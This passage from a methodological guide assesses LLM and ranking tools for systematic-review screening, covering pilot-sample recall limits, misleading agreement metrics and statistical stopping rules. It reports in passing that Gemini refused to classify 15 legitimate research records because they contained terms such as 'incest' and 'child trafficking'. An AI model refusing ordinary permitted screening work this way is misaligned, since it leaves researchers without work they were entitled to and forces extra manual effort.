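The first check missed all six errors, probably not by bad luck. Even if the six papers were so hard to judge that a person reading alone would wrongly reject each of them half the time, the chance of rejecting all six would be only one in 64. A common cause seems more likely, such as a reviewer who deferred to the model's stated reasons, or a reviewer and a model that misapplied the criteria in the same way. Either could also happen in a review like that of Oliveira and colleagues, where the reviewer knew that the model had rejected every record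 in the pile. Even when one person reads every exclusion, a second person who doesn't know the first decisions has to check them to measure how many errors remain.

Luck played a part in exposing the problem. With six errors among 77 abstracts, a random sample of ten would have contained none of them about 42% of the time, in which case the review would probably have been published with 31 reports.

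Citation searching had also failed to recover the six missed papers. Before submitting, the team had checked the reference lists of its included reports and searched for newer papers citing six key ones. This produced 297 further records (by coincidence the same number as the rejected titles) and no eligible study. The team screened only the new records from these sources, and the six missed papers were already among the 420 records from the original search. If one of them had appeared in a reference list, the team would have set it aside as already screened. This common procedure prevents citation searching from recovering papers that a screener wrongly rejected.

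Correcting the abstract stage took little work, since one person found the last four reports by reading 75 abstracts and eight more full papers. Lee and Song did not re-screen the 297 rejected titles, because the second surgeon had disputed none of the 20 in the sample. Even with no disputes in a sample that small, about 40 papers could have been missed among the 297, more than the whole review now includes.

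## Testing the tool on a pilot sample: the three-model agreement workflow

A team can also test its tool on a sample of the review's records before relying on its decisions for the rest. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) presents a proof of concept for a workflow built around such a test. The workflow uses GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, three general-purpose language models from different companies that were all old by 2026. It accepts the models' label for a record only when all three agree, and people decide the other records.

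At least two people independently screen 10% to 20% of the records and settle their disagreements. If they disagree too often, they clarify the criteria and screen another batch. The team writes the criteria into a prompt, runs one model on the sample, and revises the prompt until the model's labels match the human decisions well enough. The team then runs the other two models on the sample with the finished prompt. If the labels on which all three models agree still match the human decisions poorly, the team abandons the method and screens by hand, having lost a few hours and a little money. Otherwise, the models label the remaining records.

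By default, two people screen the records on which the models disagree. To reduce the work, one person can screen them instead, with the models' majority vote as the second opinion and a colleague settling any conflicts.

The models wrongly exclude a relevant record only if all three reject it. If each model missed 10% of relevant records and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss one relevant record in a thousand. But models given the same prompt and trained on similar text often make the same mistakes, so the real rate is higher.

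### The example review

Hilkenmeier and colleagues tested the workflow on their own review of 2,514 records. A subject expert, a methodologist and a research assistant each screened the same 249 records. Their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (this measure corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). After discussing the criteria, they screened another 222 records and reached 0.82. The team revised the prompt 22 times, after which the three models agreed on 402 of the 471 records. Among those 402, the models kept 49 of the 50 relevant records.

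The models agreed on 1,647 of the other 2,043 records. That left 396 for people to screen, about 16% of all records in the review, including 15 that Gemini refused to classify because they contained terms such as "incest" and "child trafficking". The assistant screened the 396 without seeing the models' labels and disagreed with the majority vote on 120, which the expert helped to settle.

The team calculated that the workflow reduced the number of human decisions by over 70%, from 5,028 to 1,458. However, they counted only two of the three people who screened the pilot sample. Including the third brings the total to 1,929, a reduction of 62%.

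The assistant also screened the 1,647 records that the models had decided, only to evaluate the method. These results are the best evidence in the paper because nobody had used those records to write the prompt. The models had rejected only one of the 187 records that the assistant judged relevant, a recall of 99.5%. Precision was 82%, down from 92% on the pilot. However, these figures are measured against one person's judgements, which are imperfect. In ordinary use, nobody would read these records at this stage, and the models would exclude 1,421 of them without anyone checking.

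### What the stop criterion lets through

The paper suggests abandoning the method if alpha is below 0.8 or F1, the combined score for precision and recall, is below 0.9. Hilkenmeier and colleagues applied the three-model rule to six datasets: the pilot, their whole review, and four that other teams had published. Recall, alpha and F1 in the table cover only the records on which the models agreed. The last column shows what each team would have done if it had followed the criterion.

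| Dataset | Records left to people | Recall | Alpha | F1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 43 of 200 (22%) | 97% | 0.91 | 0.96 | Continue |
| Meijboom | 57 of 132 (43%) | 100% | 0.62 | 0.78 | Stop |
| Menon | 67 of 173 (39%) | 85% | 0.89 | 0.92 | Continue |
| Measles | 365 of 1,998 (18%) | 88% | 0.86 | 0.91 | Continue |
| Own review, pilot | 69 of 471 (15%) | 98% | 0.94 | 0.95 | Continue |
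| Own review, all | 450 of 2,499 (18%) | 99% | 0.90 | 0.91 | Continue |

The criterion would have rejected the method on the Meijboom records, the only set where the models lost no relevant papers. Their only fault there was keeping many irrelevant ones. It would have approved the method on the Menon records, where the models lost 15% of the relevant papers, and on the measles records, where they lost 12%. The published rates imply that the measles losses were roughly 60 relevant papers. Recall of 85% and 88% is about what one person working alone achieved in the Cochrane Crowd trial, and well below what a pair achieved.

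Hilkenmeier and colleagues present the Meijboom case as an example of the safeguard working. The safeguard did what they designed it to do, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, and alpha penalizes missing a relevant study as much as reading an irrelevant one. They allow teams to choose other measures and thresholds, and a minimum recall would be the obvious addition.

They also found that full agreement had better average scores than a simple majority vote on every measure, but the comparison is unfair because the majority vote had to decide every record. The full-agreement scores leave out the records on which the models disagreed, which are presumably harder. A fairer test would add the human decisions on those records and score both methods on the full set.

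### How many relevant records a pilot needs

Even a criterion based on recall is unreliable when the pilot contains few relevant records. Suppose a review has 3,000 records, of which 2% are relevant. A pilot of 20% contains 600 records and about 12 relevant ones. If the tool finds all 12, its measured recall is 100%, but that estimate is based on only 12 records.

If the tool's true recall is *r*, the probability that it finds all 12 relevant records in the pilot is *r*^12, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.78. So the team can be 95% confident only that recall is at least 78%. A tool with 78% recall would miss about 11 of the 48 relevant records outside the pilot.

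For a pilot with *n* relevant records and no misses, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/*n*). It reaches 95% when *n* is 59. At 2% prevalence, finding 59 relevant records means screening about 2,950 records by hand, almost the entire review. The pilot needs 93 relevant records if the tool misses one, and 124 if it misses two.

| Prevalence | Relevant records in a pilot of 600 | Lowest plausible recall if the tool finds them all | Records to screen by hand to show 95% recall |
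|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 37% | 11,800 |
| 1% | 6 | 61% | 5,900 |
| 2% | 12 | 78% | 2,950 |
| 5% | 30 | 90% | 1,180 |
| 12% | 72 | 96% | 490 |

These figures are calculated as if the review's records were a sample from an unlimited population. A team that cares only about its own 3,000 records can stop earlier, at about 1,600, which is still more than half the screening. If the tool had missed four of the 60 relevant records, a random sample of that size would very probably include at least one of the four.

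Low prevalence is normal. The five sepsis datasets in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) had 1,038 to 5,628 records each and a prevalence of 0.5% to 2.0%. For *SciLitBench* (2026), researchers labelled 2,000 records by hand and found 52 relevant ones. Even if a tool kept all 52, that would show only that its recall was at least 94%. The researchers also tried many combinations of model votes on the labelled records and chose the most precise one with perfect recall. With so many combinations, some could have reached perfect recall by luck, so the true lower limit is below 94%. The researchers then applied the chosen combination to 40,981 unlabelled records, though they later had people check a sample of 500 that it had rejected.

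Hilkenmeier and colleagues' example review was unusually favourable because about 12% of its records were relevant. Finding 49 of 50 relevant records in the pilot puts recall at 91% or more, if we ignore the effect of the 22 revisions.

A small pilot is much more useful for detecting a bad tool than for confirming a good one. A tool with 50% recall would find all 12 relevant records only once in 4,096 pilots. A tool with 80% recall would do so 7% of the time, and one with 90% recall 28% of the time. A team that allows no misses would also reject a tool with 95% recall in nearly half of all pilots.

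*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025), a set of recommendations for evaluating these tools, advises teams to set the largest acceptable loss of relevant studies in advance, test on a random sample, and report confidence intervals. Its example is a lower confidence limit for recall above 80%. By the calculation above, meeting that limit takes 14 relevant records with no misses, or about 700 labelled records at 2% prevalence. This is attainable, but a tool that meets it might still miss nearly a fifth of the relevant studies.

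Madeyski and colleagues object to binomial intervals, the kind used here, because abstracts in a review are unlikely to be independent. The objection is fair if a team takes the first 600 records from one database, which may share a topic or a year. It matters much less if the team draws the pilot at random, since the randomness then comes from the draw. Instead of binomial intervals, they suggest taking many smaller samples from the pilot and seeing how the scores vary. This can't help when the tool has found all 12 relevant records, because every smaller sample would also show a recall of 100%.

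### Why 98% agreement is a poor test

The protocol *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* uses a different criterion, 98% agreement with the reviewers on batches of 300 records. If a batch contains six relevant records, a tool that rejects everything matches 294 of the reviewers' 300 decisions and just passes. A tool that keeps all six relevant records and ten irrelevant ones matches 290, or 96.7%, and fails. The team revises its prompts until the model passes, so each round may push the model towards rejecting more records.

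Testing batch after batch also gives a mediocre tool several chances to pass. A tool that agrees with people on 97% of all records would pass any one batch about one time in five. But the workflow does use new records for each batch, so the batch that the tool finally passes was not used in earlier revisions.

As further protection, two models screen every record, and people read any record that either model keeps or marks as uncertain. But the team would tune its tools to a score that rewards rejection, and nobody would read the records that both models exclude, although the protocol lists human verification of all decisions as a strength. An early search of one of the three databases returned 38,137 records.

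Agreement can be badly misleading, as an experiment with real records shows. *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared five models' decisions with human decisions on 500 random records from a review of urban green space and mental health. Eight of the records were relevant. The last row, added here for comparison, shows a tool that rejects every record.

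| Model | Agreement with people | Relevant records found | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 70.2% | 8 of 8 | 149 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.0% | 8 of 8 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 7 of 8 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 7 of 8 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.0% | 3 of 8 | 10 |
| Rejecting everything | 98.4% | 0 of 8 | 0 |

Agreement rises down the table while recall falls, and only the last row would meet the humanitarian protocol's threshold. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve the problem, since Cohen's kappa was also highest for DeepSeek (0.27, against 0.16 for Gemini).

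The study had too few relevant records, though, to show which model is best. Its 95% interval for Gemini's perfect recall runs from 68% to 100%. Some misses were also minor. DeepSeek applied a narrow definition of "mental health" and rejected studies of well-being, some of which the human reviewers had kept as doubtful cases and later dropped at full text.

The same thing happens in larger datasets. Madeyski and colleagues re-examined a test in which one small model agreed with people on 96% of 4,496 records but found none of the 172 relevant ones. In another test, with 9,695 records, the most accurate of nine models was right 94.4% of the time but missed 63% of the relevant studies. GPT-4o was right only 81.7% of the time but missed 6%. To choose between models, they recommend a score that counts a relevant record ten times as heavily as an irrelevant one, though they admit they have no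 independent reason for choosing ten. A team can avoid choosing a weight by setting a minimum recall and picking the tool that meets it while letting through the fewest irrelevant records.

### Why recall doesn't carry over between reviews

The evidence suggests that published tests are poor predictors of how a model will do on a new review, so a team may need a large pilot. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested the same models on two psychiatric reviews. Review 1, on digital monitoring of mental health, had 821 records and 63 included studies. Review 2, on how many patients have early warning symptoms before a psychosis, had 7,741 records and 71 included studies.

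| Model | Recall, Review 1 | Recall, Review 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini Flash | 98% | 21% |
| Grok-4-fast | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 52% |

A team that had tested GPT-5 on the first review would have expected it to miss a tenth of the eligible studies in the second, but it missed almost half. The team could not have detected this from accuracy, which rose from 89% to 97%. The second review's criteria may have been harder to judge from an abstract, because they included studies that reported how common the warning symptoms were but excluded those that had recruited patients because they had those symptoms.

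The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Godhwani and Benrimoh reorganised the criteria and told the models to lean towards inclusion, Grok-4-fast found 60 of the 71 studies, up from 31. It also kept 1,896 irrelevant records, up from 159.

They then had a second model, GPT-5-nano, check Grok-4-fast's decisions, and counted a study as found if either model kept it. The pair found all 63 studies in Review 1 but only 31 of 71 in Review 2. The three-model workflow assumes that a rejection is right when the models agree, but here both models wrongly rejected the other 40 studies. The comparison is not exact, because there were only two models and the second saw the first one's answer, whereas Hilkenmeier and colleagues had each model label the records separately.

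The variation between two reviews could be due to chance, but a much larger comparison found it too. *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025) tested nine models on 34,528 records from 24 software engineering reviews. Average recall across the models ranged from 28% in one review to 86% in another. The seven larger models differed less from one another, with average recall between 38% and 66%. Every review used the same general prompt with no tuning, so a team that refined its prompt would probably do better. The models are also no longer current, and newer ones may miss fewer studies.

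The gap may be smaller between reviews that share criteria. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), one system screened papers on seven pathogens under one research group's rules, and recall ranged from 64% for Marburg virus to 77% for Zika. That range is narrower, but a team that relied on the Zika figure would still have overestimated recall for Marburg.

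Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, measured recall on their own review by checking two versions of Meta's Llama model against 150 records that people had labelled, 80 of them relevant. Llama 3.3 found 54 (67.5%, 95% interval 57% to 77%) and Llama 4 Scout found 64 (80%, interval 70% to 87%). Neither matched the average single human screener in the Cochrane Crowd trial, and the team had not set a minimum recall for continuing. It used both models on all 1,888 records and sent their disagreements and low-confidence decisions to people. This should have recovered some of the missed studies, but the paper reports recall only for each model alone, so a reader can't tell how many relevant records both models rejected with confidence.

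The paper describes the sample as random, and 53% of it was relevant. That rate would imply about 1,000 relevant records in the whole search, but only 390 passed screening. Either the sample was not representative, people judged it more generously than the rest, or screening missed many relevant studies.

### Where to find more relevant records

When relevant records are scarce, reviewers can enrich the sample with more of them than random selection would provide. With 80 relevant records among 150, Wang, Qasem and colleagues could estimate recall to within about ten percentage points. A random sample from a review with 2% prevalence would need 4,000 records to contain as many. Enrichment also inflates precision. Llama 4 Scout's precision was 89% in this sample, but it would be about 12% at 2% prevalence with the same error rates.

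Enriching the sample with well-known papers or promising titles will make the tool look better than it is, as sentinel records do. Weighted random sampling is more reliable, and it also works for checking exclusions. Suppose a team ranks its 3,000 records and the top 500 hold 50 of the 60 relevant ones. If it reads those 500 and a random tenth of the other 2,500, it will see about 51 relevant records, compared with 15 in a simple random sample of the same size. But the single relevant record from the lower group represents ten, so the estimate is least reliable for the studies that are hardest to spot. Estimated recall is 100% if the tool keeps all 51 records, and 83% if it rejects only that one.

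Old reviews on the same topic can also supply labelled records, including hundreds of relevant ones, without new screening. These records are useful for choosing between models and drafting a prompt, but they are weaker as a final test because the old review's criteria will differ from the new one's and the published review may be in a model's training data. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 evaluations of language models as screeners and found only one that had reused old reviews and reported choosing data published after the model's release.

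*Using OpenAI's GPT API models for Title and Abstract Screening*, a guide to a software package, shows teams how to build a test set and decide whether a model is good enough to be the second screener in their own review. *Generative pretrained transformer models can function as highly reliable second screeners* (Vembye, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) offers a benchmark scheme for interpreting the results.

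An earlier version of the same review makes an even better pilot sample, because the question and criteria stay the same. For *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, Rao, Boutrous and colleagues (2026) screened 15,976 records by hand after a search in June 2025. A second search a year later brought the total to 41,143, and two language models will screen the additions. The team will first run the models on the 2025 records, using recall as the main measure of safety. People will later audit a sample of the exclusions. Even at a prevalence of 0.4%, the 2025 set would contain more than the 59 relevant records needed to show 95% recall.

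The 2025 decisions are an imperfect test because they contain human errors. The vocabulary of a fast-moving field also changes within a year, so the new records may be harder for the models than the old ones. Auditing the new exclusions can detect some of that change, which the old records cannot.

### Keeping test records apart

Like a sample of exclusions, a pilot is no longer a fair test of a prompt once the team has used it to revise that prompt. Hilkenmeier and colleagues revised their prompt 22 times on the 471 pilot records, then used the same records to decide whether the method was good enough. The green-space study also refined its prompt on the 500 records it used for scoring, so its results may be slightly optimistic, as its paper acknowledges. Godhwani and Benrimoh rewrote their criteria because the models had done badly on Review 2, then measured the improvement on the same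 review.

In the example review the damage seems to have been small, since recall held up on the 1,647 later records. The fall in precision may reflect the tuning, or an assistant who was stricter than the three reviewers together. The team could have avoided this uncertainty without extra work by using one of its two existing batches, of 249 and 222 records, to write the prompt and testing it once on the other.

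Splitting the sample makes the shortage of relevant records worse. If 12 relevant records are split into six for development and six for testing, a perfect score on the test half shows only that recall is at least 61%. With so few relevant records, a team may do better to use the whole pilot to clarify its criteria and improve the prompt, and stop if the tool still misses several. Otherwise, it can freeze the prompt, run the tool, and use its remaining reading time to check a random sample of the excluded records. These records won't have been used to develop the prompt, and any studies the tool missed will be among the exclusions.

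## Ranking records and deciding when to stop reading

In prioritised screening, the software sets the order in which people read the records, and people decide which ones to exclude. A relevant record that the software misjudges stays in the list, probably near the bottom, and the review loses it only if people stop reading before they reach it. So the team has to decide when to stop reading instead of which exclusions to check.

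Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) describe in *When to stop reviewing* how ASReview, an open-source screening program, runs the active-learning cycle introduced earlier. The program converts each title and abstract into numbers, typically based on how often each word appears in that text and how rare it is in the others, and fits its model to the records reviewers have already labelled. It refits the model and reorders the unread records after every new decision, whereas other tools refit after a batch of decisions.

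A good ranking puts most of the relevant records near the start. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated screening ranked records, using 81 sets that people had already screened in full. To find 99% of the relevant records, people would have needed to read at most 32% of the list in the best quarter of simulations and more than 66% in the worst quarter. The median was 49%.

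Those savings are available only to someone who knows when 99% has been reached. The researchers knew because they already had the correct decision for every record, but a team in the middle of a review does not know. Reading the whole list in ranked order still helps, because the team can start fetching and assessing full papers while colleagues work through the unpromising records that remain. To reduce the amount of reading, the team needs a stopping rule.

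### Rules of thumb

Some teams read a fixed share of the list. Kempny and colleagues cite a review that stopped after 5% to 11% of its records. Others stop after a set number of irrelevant records in a row, often 50, 100 or 200. To test these rules, Kempny and colleagues ran ASReview 7,000 times on each of five finished reviews, varying the starting set. The table gives averages, with the number of irrelevant records in a row converted from a percentage into a count.

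| Topic of the review | Records | Relevant | Share read to find every relevant record | Longest run of irrelevant records between two relevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain blood vessel disease and dementia | 4,878 | 10 | 3% | about 100 |
| Predicting software faults | 8,793 | 104 | 13% | about 840 |
| Older cancer patients' role in decisions | 1,970 | 33 | 38% | about 450 |
| Treatments for Wilson disease | 2,873 | 26 | 43% | about 900 |
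| A drug for haemophilia | 975 | 74 | 77% | about 140 |

No fixed share of the list works for all five reviews. Reading half would waste over 2,000 readings in the dementia review and usually miss studies in the haemophilia review. Stopping after 100 irrelevant records in a row would be roughly right for dementia and far too early for Wilson disease. The criterion is strict, because one oddly worded study at the bottom of the list makes a run fail. Missing one of the 26 Wilson disease studies would still leave a recall of 96%. But a team cannot know beforehand which kind of list it has.

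A long run of irrelevant records is also weaker evidence of high recall than it seems. Suppose a team has found 100 relevant records and 2% of the unread ones are relevant. If 500 records are unread, the team has missed 10 and its recall is 91%, but if 5,000 are unread, it has missed 100 and its recall is 50%. The team might see an equally long run of irrelevant records in both cases.

Kempny and colleagues mention a 2024 review by Adamse and colleagues of why people join organised crime groups. It had 35,353 records, and the team stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row, having read 2,908. If those 100 had been a random sample of the unread records, finding nothing relevant among them would still have been compatible with more than 900 relevant records in the roughly 32,000 left unread. That upper limit is too pessimistic, because the 100 were the records the model ranked as most likely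 to be relevant at that point. Still, the team found more relevant studies among the unread records when it checked the reference lists of the included studies.

The ranking can also leave a whole group of relevant records near the bottom. The EPPI Centre's *Stopping Criteria for Priority Screening*, a guide for users of EPPI-Reviewer, warns that a reader may suddenly hit a "new seam" of relevant records unlike those found so far. The model learns what is relevant from earlier examples, so it ranks a different kind of record low until somebody happens to read one. Repke and colleagues also saw this in early experiments, where the yield often dropped to nothing for a while and then rose again. They found that a larger random starting set made this less common, presumably because it is more likely to contain an example of each kind, and they settled on 500 records.

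The model's scores are not a safe guide either. EPPI-Reviewer lets users see them, and in the guide's example the highest score among the 8,986 listed records is 0.257. Repke and colleagues point out that a score may only measure how far a record lies from the model's dividing line, or how much it resembles earlier records, so 0.257 may not mean a 26% chance of relevance.

### Estimating the total from a sample

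A team can also screen a random sample first, use it to estimate how many relevant records the whole search contains, and read the ranked list until it has found about that many. The EPPI Centre calls this the most rigorous of its three practical options. In the guide's example, 20 relevant records in a sample of 500 imply about 200 in a search of 5,000.

The estimate of 200 relevant records is imprecise. A sample with 20 relevant records in 500 is compatible with anything from roughly 130 to 300 in the whole search. If the true number is 300, a team that stops after finding 200 has a recall of 67%. If it is 150, the team will never find 200 and will read every record.

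Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how often a team stops at the wrong point when it estimates the number of relevant records from a sample. Their example is a search of 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, in which the team samples 1,000 and aims for 95% recall. In 48% of cases the estimate is too low and the team stops before reaching its target. In 29% it is so high that the team reads the entire list. The method saves work and meets the target in the other 23%.

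The EPPI Centre's guide suggests combining the estimate with a plateau in the number of relevant records found, which should catch some of the worst errors. It also recommends Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's statistical test as an alternative.

### A test of a recall target

In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method, the team reads from the top of the ranked list for a while, then switches to records drawn at random from those still unread. The team uses the random draws to test the hypothesis that recall is still below the target. If the draws contain so few relevant records that this hypothesis becomes implausible, the team can stop.

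The test needs five numbers:

- *N*, the number of unread records when random drawing starts
- *A*, the number of relevant records found before that
- *n*, the number of records drawn at random since
- *k*, the number of relevant ones among those drawn
- *T*, the target recall, such as 0.95

The team first calculates the smallest number of relevant records that could have been in the unread pile, when drawing started, for recall to be below the target now:

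*K* = ⌊(*A* + *k*)/*T* − *A* + 1⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The team then asks how likely it would be to draw *k* or fewer relevant records if the pile had contained exactly *K*. Because nobody draws the same record twice, the answer comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

*p* = Σ C(*K*, *i*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*), summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

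Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* items from *a*. If the pile held more than *K* relevant records, finding this few would be even less likely, so *p* is the highest this probability can be when recall is below the target. When *p* falls below 0.05, the team can stop and report 95% confidence that it has reached its target.

If a team has found 95 relevant records and has 7,000 unread, five more relevant records among the unread would mean it has found 95 of 100, or exactly 95%. Six more would mean it has found 95 of 101, or 94.1%. So *K* is 6, and the team has to rule out six or more relevant records among the unread.

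Suppose a team has read 3,000 of 10,000 records in ranked order and then draws *n* records at random from the remaining 7,000. If none of them is relevant, *p* is approximately (1 − *n*/7,000)^6. It is 0.40 after 1,000 draws, 0.13 after 2,000 and 0.05 after about 2,750. The team would then have read 5,750 records and saved a little over 40% of the reading.

If one of the drawn records is relevant, the test is harder to pass. The team has then found 96 relevant records, *K* rises to 7, and *p* is the probability of drawing at most one of the seven. The team would need about 3,650 draws in total instead of 2,750.

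Now suppose the team had found 950 relevant records, again with 7,000 unread. Recall is below 95% only if at least 51 of the unread records are relevant. Checking about 400 unread records at random and finding none relevant is enough to rule that out.

The audits of excluded records described earlier used the same reasoning to put an upper limit on missed records. The test also relates this reasoning to recall, which gives reviewers a definite point at which to stop reading.

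### Why certainty costs most in small reviews

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of relevant records found, always with 7,000 unread records, a 95% target and no relevant records among the draws.

| Relevant records found | Fewest remaining that would put recall below 95% | Random records to read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6,650 |
| 20 | 2 | about 5,430 |
| 50 | 3 | about 4,420 |
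| 95 | 6 | about 2,750 |
| 200 | 11 | about 1,670 |
| 500 | 27 | about 730 |
| 950 | 51 | about 400 |

If a team has found fewer than 19 relevant records, missing one takes recall below 95%. To be 95% sure that the unread pile doesn't contain a relevant record, the team must read 95% of it. For a given number found, that share stays about the same whether 700 or 70,000 records remain.

A stopping test can require more reading when few records are relevant. One of the 21 collections that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen used, from software engineering, had 47 relevant records among 5,999. With the ranking, people would have found 45 of the 47 after reading fewer than 1,000 records. But the test then had to rule out three relevant records among the 5,029 that remained, which takes at least 3,180 random draws. In a review of proton beam therapy with 240 relevant records, the test had to rule out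 13 among 3,369, which takes at least 690 draws.

A team can shorten the test by lowering its recall target or its confidence level. With 95 relevant records found and 7,000 unread, lowering the target from 95% to 90% reduces the draws from about 2,750 to 1,670, and a target of 80% takes about 820. Keeping the 95% target but accepting 80% confidence takes about 1,650. These choices are reasonable for a rapid review if the team makes them before it sees the results and reports them.

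The test does not depend on the quality of the ranking. If the ranking is poor, the team finds relevant records among its random draws and has to keep reading, which takes longer but does not cause it to miss studies. This is the test's main advantage over the rules of thumb, which fail without warning when the ranking is poor.

Like an audit of exclusions, though, certified recall depends on the reader. A certified recall of 95% means 95% of the records this reader would have kept. For a single reader who recognises 86.6% of relevant records, like those in the Cochrane Crowd trial, recall of all relevant records would be about 82%. For a pair who recognise 97.5%, it would be about 93%.

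### Treating the ranked list as a random sample

The drawback of random drawing is that people stop reading the most promising records and start reading arbitrary ones. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen therefore also tried a shortcut. They treated the most recently read records in the ranked list as if they had been drawn at random and calculated *p* from them. They did this for every possible starting point and used the lowest *p*. In their main procedure, the team uses this figure only to decide when to switch to random drawing (once it drops to about 0.5), whereas in the shortcut the team stops reading as soon as it drops below 0.05.

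Picking the lowest of thousands of *p* values would normally make a test far too easy to pass. Ranking makes up for this because ranked records should be more likely to be relevant than the rest of the pile, so a run with no relevant records is stronger evidence for stopping than a random draw of the same length. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen admit that they did not formally work out the effect of repeated testing, and relied on simulation to show that it was small.

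They ran each rule 100 times on every collection, aiming for 95% recall. The version with random drawing missed the target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. The shortcut missed it in 1% of runs and saved 17%. Stopping after 50 consecutive irrelevant records saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs. Recall in the worst 5% of those runs was 53% or lower, according to *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024).

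An average saving of 15% to 17% is modest. Five of the collections had fewer than 500 records, and the ranking model was basic, so a large review with a better model should save more.

In the largest comparison so far, Repke and colleagues applied 15 stopping methods, each with a range of settings, to 223 simulated screenings. Only the Callaghan and Müller-Hansen test never stopped before reaching its recall target. One method estimated the number of relevant records from a random sample and stopped once that many had been found, but it missed a 95% recall target about half the time. Stopping after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row gave an average recall of only 34%.

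That last figure probably makes the rule look worse than it is. In at least a tenth of the simulations recall was close to zero, which suggests that the rule stopped screening during the random starting set, where long runs of irrelevant records are normal. A sensible reviewer would start counting irrelevant records only after the ranking had begun. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's 39% failure rate, though still high, is a better guide to what such a reviewer could expect.

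The test's weakness was stopping late. In more than half of the cases, people would have read over half of the records they could have skipped with a perfectly timed stop. A test run at 95% confidence can fail up to 5% of the time, so one that never fails is more cautious than it needs to be.

This result has two limits. Müller-Hansen helped devise the test and co-wrote the comparison, though the paper discloses this and its code is public. More important, Repke and colleagues left out collections with fewer than 1,000 records and those with a very low share of relevant ones. In many medical reviews, 1% or less of the records are relevant. The shortcut's assumption is least likely to hold there, since a few unusual studies may make up a large part of the total. If the model ranks those studies below the average unread record, a run of irrelevant records near the top is no evidence that they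 don't exist. Random draws are safer for a team with few relevant studies.

### Do people have to read every abstract?

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, conclude that they do. They repeated the published database searches for the 25 most recent Cochrane reviews, as of May 2025, that had at least five included studies. The searches returned between 152 and 39,132 abstracts each. They then checked where two tools ranked the publications that the Cochrane reviews had included, separating main reports of a study's results from supplementary ones such as protocols and interim findings.

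GPT-5 ranked all 144,120 abstracts. Its prompt listed the review's criteria, gave one included study as an example, and asked whether the abstract described a randomised trial. ASReview can't take written criteria, so the team gave it three included abstracts and then labelled records in the order it presented them. Labelling was slow, so they used ASReview on only ten of the reviews and stopped after 500 records in each.

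| | GPT-5, 25 reviews | ASReview, 10 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 144,120 | 80,298 |
| Included publications | 1,123 | 419 |
| Reading allowed | Top 15% | First 500 per review |
| Main reports found | 425 of 535 (79%) | 208 of 233 (89%) |
| Supplementary reports found | 383 of 588 (65%) | 165 of 186 (89%) |

GPT-5 ranked some included publications very low. People would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to reach the last main report and 96% to reach the last supplementary report. Sung and colleagues argue that neither tool is reliable enough to let people skip the lower-ranked abstracts, since every eligible study has to be found. They make an exception for scoping reviews, which map a field and can tolerate some missed studies.

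The authors describe their conditions as worst-case, and their conclusion depends heavily on them. They decided in advance that a tool would be highly useful only if it put *every* included publication in the top 500 or the top 15%. Human screeners would usually miss at least one included publication too. The ten ASReview reviews had about 42 included publications each, and a pair of screeners with 97.5% recall would find all 42 only about a third of the time.

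The limit of 500 abstracts per review was also tight. Across the ten reviews, people could read at most 5,000 of 80,298 abstracts, about 6%, in which they found 89% of the included publications. For any review with more than about 3,300 abstracts, 500 is less than the 15% that the team's own criterion allowed. The 46 publications that ASReview hadn't yet presented might have turned up in the next few hundred records or only at the end, and Sung and colleagues acknowledge that more reading might have found them all with reasonable effort. The pooled total doesn't show whether the 46 were spread across the reviews or came mostly from one or two large ones.

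Counting supplementary reports separately also makes the results look worse, since a review that finds a trial's main report has not missed the trial. GPT-5's 79% recall for main reports is the more relevant figure, but it is still lower than the recall of an average single screener reading everything. GPT-5 ranked the abstracts without learning from any reviewer's decisions, though, so it had no chance to correct a misreading of the criteria.

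The experiment shows that a team can't safely stop at 500 records or at 15% just because a tool usually puts relevant studies near the top. Sung and colleagues didn't try a proper stopping test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team using one would lose studies.

A stopping test would not have saved these reviews much reading, however. The average ASReview review had about 8,030 abstracts, and people had found about 37 included publications after reading 500. To show 95% recall, the team would need to rule out two more included publications among the 7,530 unread abstracts, which takes at least 5,850 random draws with none relevant. It would have read about 80% of the abstracts before it could stop, and more if the draws turned up any of the missing publications. "Read nearly everything" is therefore sound advice for a team that wants proof of high recall in a typical Cochrane review,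 because the review includes few studies, not because the tools rank them badly. A better model would shorten the ranked part of the reading, but the team would still need most of the random draws.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

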